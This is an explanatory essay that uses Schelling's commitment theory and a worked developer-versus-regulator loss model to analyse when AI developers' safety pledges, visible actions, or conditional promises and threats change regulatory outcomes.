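# Binding Safety Pledges by AI Developers When Regulators Respond to What They See

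## The developer, the regulator and a worked example

A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer about how it will act on safety, such as which tests it will run before it releases a system or when it will stop and add protections. The pledge is binding if the developer would be worse off breaking it than keeping it, or if the developer can't break it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published many pledges, and over the same years governments have had to decide how tightly to regulate these companies. A regulator that sees a careful developer may settle for lighter rules than it would otherwise have written, or may take the care as proof that stricter rules are feasible. A developer that expects a response therefore has a reason to think about what it lets the regulator see.

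In a hypothetical case, a developer announces in March that outside experts will test each of its new models for dangerous abilities before release. In June, a regulator decides how strict its licensing rules will be. Whether the announcement affects that decision may depend on what the regulator can see. If it can send an inspector to watch the tests, it can respond to the tests themselves, and it's unclear what the announcement adds. If nobody outside the company can see the tests, the regulator has only the announcement to go on and needs a reason to believe it.

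### Tying one's own hands

A company can gain by giving up options when somebody else is trying to guess what it will do. This seems odd at first because extra options can't hurt someone choosing alone, who can always ignore them.

The classic account of this comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying so doesn't help because the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse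 it. The seller can see this and has to choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling to him at all.

The bet makes the buyer worse off at every price above $16,000 and better off at none, yet he comes out ahead. But the tactic can easily fail. A bet of $500 would have been useless, since he would still have paid up to $19,500. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) makes the general point that a penalty works only if it is large enough to change what the player would do; a smaller one is just a self-inflicted loss. The seller also has to know about the bet, and could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

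Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay deals with hard bargaining, where more for one side means less for the other. A safety pledge needn't be like that, since a developer that binds itself to more testing may well spare the regulator some unwanted work. The mechanism still applies, because the other side doesn't have to lose for a move to be strategic. Schelling defines a strategic move as any that shifts the other person's choice in one's favour by changing what that person expects one to do.

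### Acting, being seen, promising, being bound

Four things are easy to confuse in the testing case: acting first, being seen to act, promising to act, and being bound by the promise.

What the regulator knows when it decides matters much more than who acts first. If the developer hires its testers in April and tells no one, the regulator knows nothing about them in June and sets its rules on a guess, just as it would if the two had chosen at the same time.

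If an inspector sits in on the tests in May, however, the regulator can respond to what the developer has done. No promise is then necessary, at least if the developer can't dismiss the testers in July once the rules are out. Telling the regulator about the tests isn't enough. Schelling points out that a person can post a signed cheque but can't prove over the telephone that it is signed. A company blog post about testing is closer to the telephone call, because it doesn't prove that the tests took place.

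A promise, by contrast, is only a statement of what the developer will do later. Even a sincere promise, on its own, leaves the developer as free in July as it was in February.

A developer is bound to run the tests when something, such as a contract, a law or a reputation it needs to keep, makes dropping them worse for it than running them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a commitment from making a credible one. An actor makes a commitment when going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor much worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A developer might sign a strict contract with its testers that the regulator has never heard of, in which case it gives up the freedom to drop the tests and gets no response from the regulator in return. A regulator might also believe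 a promise that nothing binds the developer to keep. Schelling's description of a commitment includes both requirements, since the player reduces some of his own payoffs "visibly", so that the other side can see it, and "irreversibly", so that he can't back out.

### Four terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices in which what's best for one party depends on what another party does. Its basic concept is the best reply, the choice that serves a player best given what the other player does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game in which one player, Row, picks Up or Down and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's points and then Column's.

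| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row gets one point more from Up than from Down whatever Column does, so Up is Row's dominant choice, meaning it is the best reply to anything Column plays. Column does best by matching Row, with Left against Up and Right against Down. Column can work out that Row will play Up, so Column plays Left, and each gets one point. This is the simultaneous outcome, or Nash equilibrium. Neither player sees the other's choice or binds the other, and each player's choice is a best reply to the other's.

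Now suppose Row fixes its choice first and Column can see it. Column would answer Up with Left, and Down with Right. Up would give Row 1 point and Down would give it 2, so Row chooses Down. The result is called the leader outcome, or Stackelberg equilibrium, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before the others. Row found its move by backward induction, which the University of Chicago's *Game theory key terms* defines as considering the last mover's decision first and deducing the earlier decisions from it. The first mover works out the best reply to each of its possible moves, then picks the move whose result it likes most.

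Row plays Down, which it doesn't like, to get Column to play Right, which Row likes very much. Once Column has gone Right, Row would rather switch back to Up and collect 3. Conitzer's leader can't do that, because a Stackelberg model rules out backtracking by definition. The model also requires that the follower see the leader's choice. If Row could merely announce Down and then backtrack, the gain would disappear. Row would still gain a point by playing Up, and Column, knowing this, would play Left. Conitzer makes this point in a footnote, though it is close to the central issue for pledges.

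Schelling had already described the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. He distinguished commitment from a threat, which fixes how a player will react to the other side rather than what the player will do regardless. He also warned that writing a game out as a finished table leaves out the interesting parts, namely the timing, the messages and the means of enforcement. So we can conclude very little from a table or a pair of formulas until we specify who sees what and when, and who can still change their mind.

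### Two choices and two losses

Now put the developer in Row's place and the regulator in Column's, and let each choose a number. The developer chooses its safety effort, s, which is how much it does for safety. The regulator chooses its intervention, r, which is how much burden it imposes. Each wants its own loss to be as small as possible:

Developer's loss = ½s² − 2s + 4r

Regulator's loss = ½(10 − s − r)² + ½r²

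These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates. Nobody has measured a developer's s, and the example uses 10, 2 and 4 because they give round answers.

In the developer's loss, ½s² is the burden of safety effort. It grows faster than effort does, so the tenth safety measure adds more to the loss than the first. The next term, −2s, is the developer's benefit from safety even without a regulator, such as fewer embarrassing accidents and more trusting customers. It lowers the loss by 2 for each unit of effort. The last term, 4r, is the burden of regulation, which adds 4 for each unit of intervention.

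The regulator starts with a risk of 10. Each unit of effort, s, or intervention, r, removes one unit of risk, which leaves 10 − s − r. Because the remaining risk is squared, the regulator minds one large risk more than two risks of half the size. The term ½r² is the burden of intervening, which includes staff, political quarrels and perhaps useful products that never arrive. Without that term, the regulator would intervene until no risk remained. The formula relies heavily on the assumption that effort and intervention are substitutes, so that more of one reduces the need for the other. Modelling a regulator that reads good behaviour as a sign that it can demand more would require a different formula.

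Take the regulator's choice first. One more unit of intervention removes a unit of risk, and at the margin that's worth 10 − s − r to the regulator. It also costs r at the margin. The regulator keeps adding intervention until the gain and the cost are equal:

10 − s − r = r, so r = (10 − s)/2

The regulator's best reply is to look at the risk the developer has left and remove half of it, so each extra unit of the developer's effort reduces intervention by half a unit. Intervention is 5 if the developer makes no effort, 4 if effort is 2, and 2 if effort is 6.

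Now suppose the developer ignores the regulator's response, either because the regulator can't see what it does or because it has never considered that response. It treats 4r as a fixed charge, so the term doesn't affect its decision. The marginal cost of effort is s and the marginal benefit is 2, so the developer chooses s = 2. It would make this choice whatever the regulator did, so s = 2 is dominant, as Up was for Row.

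The regulator can work that out, and its best reply to 2 is 4, so the simultaneous outcome is s = 2 and r = 4. The developer's loss is 2 − 4 + 16 = 14. The remaining risk is 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, and the regulator's loss is 8 + 8 = 16. The developer's safety effort alone lowers its loss by 2, but regulation adds 16, and this is the only term the developer treated as outside its control. A developer that took the regulator's reply into account would choose more effort than 2, because more effort would lead to lighter rules.

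A promise alone gets the developer the lighter rules only if the regulator is trusting. Suppose the developer promises an effort of 5, and a trusting regulator that can't see inside the company sets r at 2.5. If the developer keeps its promise, its net cost of effort is 2.5 (12.5 less the 10 it gets back). If it secretly drops its effort to 2, it has a net gain of 2 instead. Breaking the promise therefore leaves it 4.5 better off, whether or not the regulator believed it. A regulator that can work this out ignores the promise and sets r at 4.

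### What "better" can mean

Whether a pledge makes things better depends on what one is measuring, and the example has four candidates: the developer's loss, the regulator's loss, the sum of the two, and the risk left over. They disagree more than one might expect. Hold the developer's effort at 2 and vary only the intervention:

| Intervention (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Sum | Risk left over |
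|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 32 | 30 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| 4 (simultaneous outcome) | 14 | 16 | 30 | 4 |
| 8 | 30 | 32 | 62 | 0 |

(A negative loss is a gain.) Each column has its lowest figure in a different row. The developer would prefer no intervention. The regulator prefers 4, so it chooses 4. The sum is lowest at 2 because it includes the burden on the developer, which the regulator doesn't count when choosing. The risk is lowest at 8, where both players are far worse off than in the simultaneous outcome.

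People who would be hurt in an accident and who pay none of the costs have good reason to look only at the last column. That column leaves out costs, though, so judging by it alone would mean removing even the last bit of risk, whatever the cost to anyone. The regulator's loss is broader because it includes both risk and the cost of intervening, but it omits how the rules affect the developer.

The sum is probably the least reliable of the four measures, though it looks like a fair compromise. It is 30 both in the simultaneous outcome and with no regulation, although having no regulation leaves twice the risk. A deeper problem is that the numbers game theorists assign to a player describe that player's own choices and trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that there is no independent yardstick for comparing the strength of different players' preferences.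 If the regulator's whole loss is multiplied by ten, the regulator still chooses 4, but the intervention that gives the lowest sum moves from 2 to 3.8. The sum can therefore rank outcomes only if someone has a reason from outside the game to put both losses in the same unit, such as money.

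## When the regulator sees the choice before replying

Suppose the inspector does get to watch the tests. The regulator now knows the developer's safety effort when it decides how much to intervene, and the developer is aware of this. The developer can no longer treat regulation as a fixed charge, because the regulator will answer any effort with its best reply, r = (10 − s)/2. Putting that reply into the developer's loss gives:

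Developer's loss = ½s² − 2s + 4 × (10 − s)/2 = ½s² − 4s + 20

Each unit of effort previously brought the developer a benefit of 2. It now brings 4, because it also reduces intervention by half a unit, and each unit of intervention adds 4 to the loss. The developer adds effort until the marginal cost, which equals s, reaches 4. It therefore chooses s = 4 and the regulator replies with r = 3, which is the leader outcome.

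| Effort (s) | Regulator's reply (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 (simultaneous outcome) | 4 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 (leader outcome) | 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Both sides do better than in the simultaneous outcome. The developer's loss falls from 14 to 12 and the regulator's from 16 to 9. The sum of their losses falls from 30 to 21 and the remaining risk from 4 to 3, so here all four measures improve. The regulator would prefer still more effort, and at s = 6 the developer would be no worse off than in the simultaneous outcome. But the developer moves first, so it chooses the level of effort that minimizes its own loss.

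### Why a pledge adds nothing

The developer in this story did the work and let the regulator see it, without promising anything. A short proof shows that binding itself in advance, as Schelling's house buyer did, would not have left it better off.

Suppose the developer makes an effort of s and the regulator sees it. The regulator's loss depends only on s and r, so it sets r = (10 − s)/2. Now suppose the developer instead signs a binding pledge to make an effort of s, and the regulator sees the pledge. The regulator again knows that effort will be s, and its loss hasn't changed, so it sets the same r. This is true for every s, so the developer chooses from the same pairs of effort and reply whether it pledges or acts. It therefore chooses s = 4 in both cases, and the regulator sets r = 3.

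A developer could also do both, pledging in March and acting in May, with the regulator seeing the act before it replies in June. The regulator then responds to the act, so the pledge can only remove some of the developer's options beforehand. A developer that pledges an effort of 4 gets an outcome it could have had without the pledge. If it pledges exactly 5, it rules out its best outcome and ends with a loss of 12.5. Giving up options helped the house buyer because the seller had to guess what he would pay later, but this regulator has already seen what the developer did.

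The result depends on all of the following assumptions:

- The regulator sees the developer's actual effort, without error, before it sets r.
- The developer can't change its effort afterwards.
- There is only one developer, so the pledge has no rivals to influence.
- The pledge names a single level of effort. It doesn't depend on what the regulator does, and it isn't a lottery over several levels.
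- The regulator cares only about effort and intervention. It doesn't reward promises for their own sake, and the pledge tells it nothing relevant that the act wouldn't.
- The regulator hasn't tied its own hands. It chooses its best reply when the time comes, and it has exactly one best reply to each level of effort.
- The pledge itself costs nothing, effort costs the same with or without it, and the developer can do in time anything that it could have pledged.

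It is easy to imagine most of these failing. Noise in what the regulator sees can be enough to make the pledge matter again. So can a rival developer, as in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which models agreements among competing developers.

The assumption about lotteries is less obvious. In the small game with Row and Column, Row got 2 points by committing to Down. Conitzer shows that Row can do better by committing to play Up 49% of the time and Down 51% of the time. Column still does slightly better with Right than with Left, and Row averages 2.49. Row can't get this by acting first, because Column would see either Up or Down and reply to that. So a pledge can serve the developer better than a visible act if it binds the developer to a lottery. In the running example a lottery doesn't help, because the regulator's reply depends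 only on average effort, and since the burden of effort is squared, varying the effort raises the developer's average burden.

Ties matter for a similar reason. If two replies served the regulator equally well, it might pick the lenient one after a pledge and the strict one after an act, and the two menus would differ. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, assume that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader likes best. The running example has no ties, because exactly one reply minimizes the regulator's loss at each level of effort.

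### Two ways a first move can fail

The assumptions about timing probably fail most often. A regulator may have to write its rules before it can observe any safety effort. Suppose the rules are due in June and the developer won't test its next model until the autumn. By then the developer can no longer lower r, so the result is again the simultaneous outcome of s = 2 and r = 4.

Alternatively, the regulator may see the effort in time, but the developer may be able to cut it later. Say the developer makes an effort of 4 in May and the regulator replies with 3 in June. In July the developer reconsiders. At s = 4, the burden of effort and the direct benefit are both 8, so they cancel out. At s = 2, the burden is 2 and the benefit is 4, so cutting its effort to 2 lowers the developer's total loss from 12 to 10. The regulator is left with a risk of 5 and a loss of 17, which is worse than the 16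 it would have had if it had not believed the display in May. So the regulator has no more reason to trust the display than a bare promise, and the result is again s = 2 and r = 4.

In both cases a binding pledge restores s = 4 and r = 3, because it lets the regulator count on effort that it can't yet see or that would otherwise disappear. The pledge cuts the developer's loss from 14 to 12 and the regulator's from 16 to 9, so the regulator may have more reason than the developer to help make pledges binding. The pledge holds only if the developer's penalty for breaking it exceeds 2.

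How much a pledge adds therefore depends on the kind of safety work. The developer can't undo a test it has already run and whose results the regulator has read, but next week it could stop monitoring how customers use a model. If three units of effort are of the first kind and a fourth is of the second, only the fourth needs a pledge. Without one, the regulator should expect an effort of 3 and reply with 3.5.

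### When leading makes things safer

Leading raised safety effort in the running example, but this was due to the regulator's reply and not to leadership as such. When the regulator replies, one more unit of effort changes the developer's loss by:

(s − 2) + 4 × (the change in r)

At the simultaneous outcome, s is 2 and the first part is zero, so only the regulator's reply matters. In the example, r falls by half a unit and the developer's loss falls by 2, so the developer wants to do more. If the regulator instead read effort as proof that stricter rules were feasible, and r rose by half a unit, the developer's loss would rise by 2 and it would want to do less than 2.

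In general, a developer that dislikes intervention puts more effort into safety when it leads if effort brings less intervention, and less if effort brings more. If the regulator wouldn't react, leading changes nothing. The developer never does worse by leading, since it could always choose its old level of effort and get the old reply. The regulator, if it prefers more effort to less, gains when leading raises effort and loses when leading lowers it. These effects on effort are reversed for a developer that wants more regulation, perhaps because regulation would hurt its competitors more.

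More effort by the developer also doesn't necessarily mean more safety overall. In the example, each extra unit of effort reduces intervention by only half a unit, so the total risk still falls. If the regulator reduced intervention by more than one unit for each unit of effort, the public would face more risk. That can't happen with the smooth formula used here, but it could if the regulator had to choose between a full statute and nothing, and a modest effort by the developer led it to choose nothing.

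Economists studying other industries have found that leading can do harm even when it works as the leader intended. *Voluntary Environmental Investment and Responsive Regulation* (Maxwell and Decker, 2006) models firms that invest in cleaner production before a regulator decides how closely to monitor them. The firms invest more if the regulator responds to their investment, but the extra investment may be bad for society as a whole. In the running example, by contrast, the leader makes too little effort, at least if one is willing to add the two losses together. Their sum keeps falling until effort reaches 6, and the leader stops before that.

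The result for product quality is more worrying. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modeled two competing sellers and found that if the high-quality seller can commit to a quality level before the government sets a minimum standard, the government sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. In an earlier version of the work, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), they showed that a minimum standard makes both sellers improve their products, cut their prices and sell more. Welfare rises, but industry profits fall because the products become more alike and the sellers have to compete harder on price. So the high-quality seller has a reason, unrelated to the quality of its own product, to want a weak standard. The running example can't show this kind of harm because its regulator worries about only one company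 and its formulas don't include customers.

### Who gets to lead

So far the developer has led. If the regulator leads instead, it gains nothing, because leading helps only if the follower's choice responds to it. The developer's best reply is s = 2 whatever r is, so the regulator can't do better than r = 4, and the outcome is the same as when both choose simultaneously.

Models of AI governance differ on whether the company or the regulator moves first. Zhang and colleagues describe the relation between AI companies and regulators as a leader-follower game in which either side can lead, and they call the leader's strategy "the best response to the best response." They suggest one order for civil uses of AI and the other for safety-critical and military uses, and say the order could also depend on how capable the systems are. Their paper offers a framework and doesn't try to establish who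 leads today.

Whether a developer can lead by visible action depends partly on the form of the law. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) distinguishes rules, which a regulator fixes before companies act, from standards, which it sets after companies have taken their first steps. Waiting lets the regulator learn about companies' costs from their actions, but a company that guesses the standard wrong has to pay to adjust. Under a standard, a developer can act before the regulator decides, whereas under a rule it can offer only a pledge.

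In *Both eyes open* (2023), AI companies see how vigilant their regulator is and then decide whether to be safe. A low-quality regulator never catches an unsafe company in this model, while a high-quality one sometimes does. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses first chooses how much to invest in safety, and its customers then decide how much to add. Only the customers bear the cost of accidents, so the supplier's reason to invest is what they will pay for a safer model.

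The most developed of these models also has a supplier and a customer, and the regulator moves before both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the regulator first sets minimum safety levels. A generalist company then builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue.

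A simple case of their model shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. (In the full model the companies bargain over the split.) Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The generalist then earns 3.2 at no cost, which is more than the 3 it earned without the rule. The specialist earns only 0.64, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.6.

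If the regulator instead sets minimums for both companies, requiring the generalist to reach 1.2 and the finished product to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment mechanism. Although the generalist moved first and in full view, without regulation each company held back because it kept only half of what its safety effort earned, and neither could bind the other to do more.

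### Pledges that only narrow the options

Real pledges seldom name an exact level of effort. A developer that promises at least twenty days of testing can still do thirty. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can bind themselves only to a set of actions. The leader first publicly commits to a set, and then the leader and the follower choose their actions at the same time. The leader can get the leader outcome if each set contains a single action, but the simultaneous outcome follows if the only available set contains every action, because the leader has then committed to nothing.

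In between, a pledge has an effect only if it blocks the leader in the direction it will later want to go. In the running example, the developer always wants to drift back to 2. A floor of s = 4 holds it at 4, the closest it can get to 2, and the regulator replies with r = 3. A ceiling of 4 still lets the developer go to 2, and the regulator, knowing this, replies with r = 4. A ceiling below 2 would bind, but it would make things worse. With a ceiling of 1, the regulator replies with r = 4.5 and the developer's loss is 16.5.

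Companies can create a ceiling on safety effort by accident, though none would announce one as such. Bizzotto and colleagues mention a classic model from 1977 in which a firm builds a large factory to put off a possible competitor and is then free to leave part of it idle. Similarly, a developer that builds a large testing laboratory limits how many tests it can run but doesn't oblige itself to run any. A regulator should be impressed only if owning the laboratory makes testing so cheap that the developer would keep testing without being obliged to. By contrast, a promise never to release a model above a certain level of risk sets a floor on safety effort, even though it is worded as a ceiling on risk.

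The outcome also depends on which floors are on offer. Suppose the only pledge available is a floor of 5, perhaps because a standards body has written just one code. The developer would have preferred 4, but its loss at 5 is 12.5, less than the 14 it gets with no pledge. So it signs, and the regulator's loss falls to 6.25, against 9 when the developer could choose its own floor. Any floor below 6 would still attract the developer. Bizzotto and colleagues prove more generally that if the available pledges divide the possible actions into ranges without gaps or overlaps, the leader does no better than in the leader outcome and no worse than in its worst simultaneous outcome.

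Bizzotto and colleagues also show that a pass-or-fail inspection can replace a binding pledge, even when the regulator never learns the developer's exact effort. Suppose that the developer pledges nothing, and an inspector tells the regulator only whether the developer's effort has reached 4. A sensible regulator assumes that a developer that passes has done just enough to pass, so it replies to a pass with r = 3 and to a fail with r = 4. The developer then makes an effort of exactly 4, as it would under a binding floor. They show that the two arrangements lead to the same outcomes in general, provided that the follower always assumes the leader picked whatever suited it best within the reported range.

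Limited commitment can still leave a leader worse off than no commitment at all. In one of their examples, two firms decide how much to produce, and with no commitment the leader would produce 5/11. Suppose instead that the leader must first commit to one of two sets. One contains amounts above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other contains everything else, including 5/11. If the leader picks the second set, the follower might expect it to produce only 1/8, and so produce a lot itself. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, which it has just ruled out. Its best remaining option is 1/8, so the follower's expectation is correct. To avoid this outcome, the leader picks the first set and produces 1/3. It earns about 0.08, compared with 0.12 if it had never had to commit.

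The trap works because each firm's best choice depends strongly on what it expects from the other. It can't arise in the running example, where the developer wants s = 2 whatever the regulator does. If some available pledge allows s = 2, the developer can choose it and be sure to lose no more than 14. A leader that may decline to commit is also fairly safe, since it can always do at least as well as its worst simultaneous outcome. A company is at risk when it must choose a pledge from someone else's list, as it would if a government required every developer to sign one of two codes of practice.

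### A release that nobody uses

Releasing a new AI model is also a first move. A regulator can see the release, and a developer can't take back a model it has made freely available for download. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied how such releases change the rules a regulator would choose. They used about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 language models had bargained, traded and tried to persuade one another. These games record what each side earned, which the calculation needs, whereas other researchers' benchmarks often test one skill at a time.

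In the study, two people called Alice and Bob each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator sets the rules of the game, such as how many rounds it lasts and whether the players may exchange messages. The regulator aims for results that are either fair or efficient. For a given set of available models, the researchers calculated what Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, and from that which rules the regulator would prefer. They added one more model and repeated the calculation. They did this for every starting set of at least two models, which came to 53,079 additions for each type of game and each aim.

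In their main example, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Under its preferred rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990. Nobody uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

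Alice did not need to make a pledge. Releasing the model gave her a new option, and the regulator changed the rules because of what she would otherwise have done with it. A binding promise to release the model would have had the same effect if the regulator had been certain of it, just as pledging and acting led to the same reply in the running example. But unlike the developer's extra safety effort, which left the regulator better off, Alice's release left the regulator with a lower fairness score, even though the regulator saw everything and chose its best reply.

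Shapira and colleagues found that this was fairly common in their games. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other, and in some settings about three in ten of those were Poisoned Apples. The researchers tried every possible release, and no developer in the study chose one to influence the regulator, so the figures show how often a release could work this way but don't show that developers release models for this purpose. The 13 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current models.

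A regulator with more power can be easier to manipulate. When the researchers also let it ban one model, the share of Poisoned Apples rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with fairness as the aim, and it rose in every other combination of game and aim too. The regulator may score better by banning a model other than the new one and changing the rules at the same time, so a release can alter its decision in more ways. The share eventually fell as the regulator gained the power to ban more models, because it had fewer unused models left to worry about.

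## Pledges that depend on what the regulator does

So far the regulator has responded to an effort that the developer had already fixed. Suppose instead that in March the developer makes a binding pledge that its effort will depend on the rules. The regulator sets the rules in June, and in the autumn the developer does what the pledge requires under those rules. This is a conditional pledge, and it can get the developer outcomes that no visible action could.

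The regulator responds to a fixed level of effort by removing half of the remaining risk, so the developer can avoid intervention only by removing all 10 units of risk itself, at a loss of 30. Under a conditional pledge, the developer's effort also depends on what the regulator does. Stricter rules may lead the developer to do less safety work, so the regulator may prefer no rules at all, even though the developer leaves a good deal of risk.

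### Promises, threats and warnings

In Schelling's (1980) sense, a threat commits a player to a reaction, so it works only if the other side moves first or can be made to. The reaction must also be something the player wouldn't otherwise want to carry out. If you tell a trespasser that you will call the police, Schelling calls that a warning, because you would call them anyway. It is a threat if you say you will shoot, and the trespasser can't be sure you mean it because you would rather not.

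A promise is a commitment to the other party, and Schelling argues that a bargain needs one whenever it leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. He notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that couldn't be sued would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would have no hold over it. The house buyer, by contrast, made his bet with a third party because the seller would gladly have released him from it.

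*Credible commitments* explains that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails to change the other side's behaviour, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds, because the promiser then has to deliver.

### A promise of more effort

Suppose the developer pledges: "If the regulator sets r = 0, we will make an effort of s. Otherwise we will do what suits us." An effort of 2 suits the developer best, so the second sentence is only a warning.

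If the regulator turns the offer down, it expects an effort of 2, sets r = 4 and has a loss of 16, as in the simultaneous outcome. If it accepts, it has no burden of intervention and its whole loss comes from the remaining risk. It accepts when that loss is no greater than 16:

½(10 − s)² ≤ 16, so 10 − s ≤ 5.66, so s ≥ 4.34

The developer offers 4.34, or slightly more to break the tie. Its loss is about 0.75, compared with 12 in the leader outcome. It makes slightly more effort than it would have as leader, and in return avoids three units of intervention.

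Asking for no intervention is also the developer's best demand. If it accepted a little intervention, it could reduce its effort by about the same amount, but for each unit it would gain about 2.3 from the lower effort and lose 4 from the intervention.

### Adding a threat

The developer can get even better terms by making refusal more painful. Suppose the pledge now ends: "Otherwise we will do nothing." A regulator that refuses faces the full risk of 10, sets r = 5 and has a loss of 25. It will now accept any effort that keeps its loss to 25 or less:

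½(10 − s)² ≤ 25, so 10 − s ≤ 7.07, so s ≥ 2.93

The developer offers 2.93 and has a loss of −1.57, which is a gain.

The developer's threat to do nothing if regulated wouldn't work without the promise. The regulator would expect the developer to return to an effort of 2 when left alone, which would give the regulator a loss of 32, so it would rather intervene and accept a loss of 25. Schelling describes games of this kind, in which a threat works only if the player also makes a promise. Here the threat reduces the effort the developer has to promise from 4.34 to 2.93.

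| | Effort (s) | Intervention (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Sum | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous outcome | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 4 |
| Leader outcome | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| Promise | 4.34 | 0 | 0.75 | 16 | 16.75 | 5.66 |
| Promise with threat | 2.93 | 0 | −1.57 | 25 | 23.43 | 7.07 |

Compared with the leader outcome, the promise lowers the developer's loss and the sum of the losses, but it raises the regulator's loss from 9 to 16 and nearly doubles the remaining risk. The regulator does no better than if the two had never communicated. With the threat added, only the developer does better than in the leader outcome.

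Conditional pledges can produce a better outcome than this. If the developer promised an effort of 7.1 in return for no intervention, its loss would be 11.0, the regulator's loss 4.2, their sum 15.2 and the remaining risk 2.9. All four figures are lower than in the leader outcome. The developer offers much less effort because it writes the terms and only has to leave the regulator no worse off than if the regulator refused.

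A regulator can get better terms just by being able to inspect the safety work before it writes its rules, because the terms depend on what happens if it refuses. The calculation for the promise assumed that a regulator that refused would have to set its rules before seeing any safety work. If it could see the work first, it could count on the leader outcome, with a loss of 9, and would reject any offer below 5.76. The developer would still gain by offering that much, since its loss would be 5.06.

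The regulator can also protect itself from the threat by acting early. Schelling says the best defence is to carry out the act before the other side makes the threat. If the regulator had irrevocably set r = 4 in February, the developer would have had nothing left to influence in March and would have made an effort of 2. The regulator's loss would have been 16 instead of 25.

The threat may not be believable anyway. If the regulator ignores it and sets r = 5, carrying out the threat gives the developer a loss of 20, whereas relenting and making an effort of 2 would reduce that loss to 18. The regulator's loss would also fall, from 25 to 17. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both parties have an interest in undoing it. The developer therefore needs a penalty greater than 2 for relenting, and the regulator mustn't be able to waive it.

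A company is unlikely to announce that it will neglect safety if regulated, but it might say that the cost of new licensing rules would force it to end its testing programme. This is a warning if it is true, and the regulator should take it into account, but it is a threat if the company would in fact keep testing under the new rules. The regulator may need to see the company's accounts to tell which it is.

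### Holding both sides to the bargain

Both sides have an incentive to break the promise. Once the regulator has irrevocably set r = 0, the developer gains 2.75 by making an effort of 2 instead of the 4.34 it promised, which leaves the regulator with a loss of 32. The penalty for breaking this promise therefore has to be larger than the penalty of 2 that was enough to enforce an unconditional pledge of 4.

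The regulator is more tempted to break the bargain. If the developer delivers its 4.34 and the regulator can still change the rules, the regulator's best reply is r = 2.83, which cuts its own loss from 16 to 8 and raises the developer's from 0.75 to 12.06. A developer that expects this won't offer the bargain. It will make an effort of 4, as any leader would, and accept the regulator's reply of 3. The promise therefore helps the developer only if the regulator is bound too, and regulators find it hard to bind themselves.

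Conditional moves generally have this problem when the other side doesn't have to go first. Schelling suggests getting round it by demanding that the other side promise in advance how it will behave, but that promise has to be enforceable. In his example, a robber finds that his rich victim has no money on him. The robber can take a hostage until the victim pays, but he must then convince the victim that he will return the hostage, and find a way to do so without getting caught.

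The developer could try to enforce the bargain itself by pledging the higher effort only for as long as the rules stay light. This requires work that it can stop, such as monitoring how customers use a model. Finished tests can show a regulator what the developer has done, but they give the developer no leverage afterwards. Even with work it can stop, an effort of 4.34 isn't enough. The regulator's loss is 16 whether it keeps the bargain or the bargain collapses, so it gains by tightening the rules and having a loss of only 8 until the developer notices. If the developer offers an effort of 6 instead, the regulator's loss under the bargain is 8. Tightening the rules would reduce that loss to 4 for a while and then raise it to 16, so a patient regulator would leave the rules alone. A developer that has to enforce the bargain itself must therefore leave some of the gain to the regulator.

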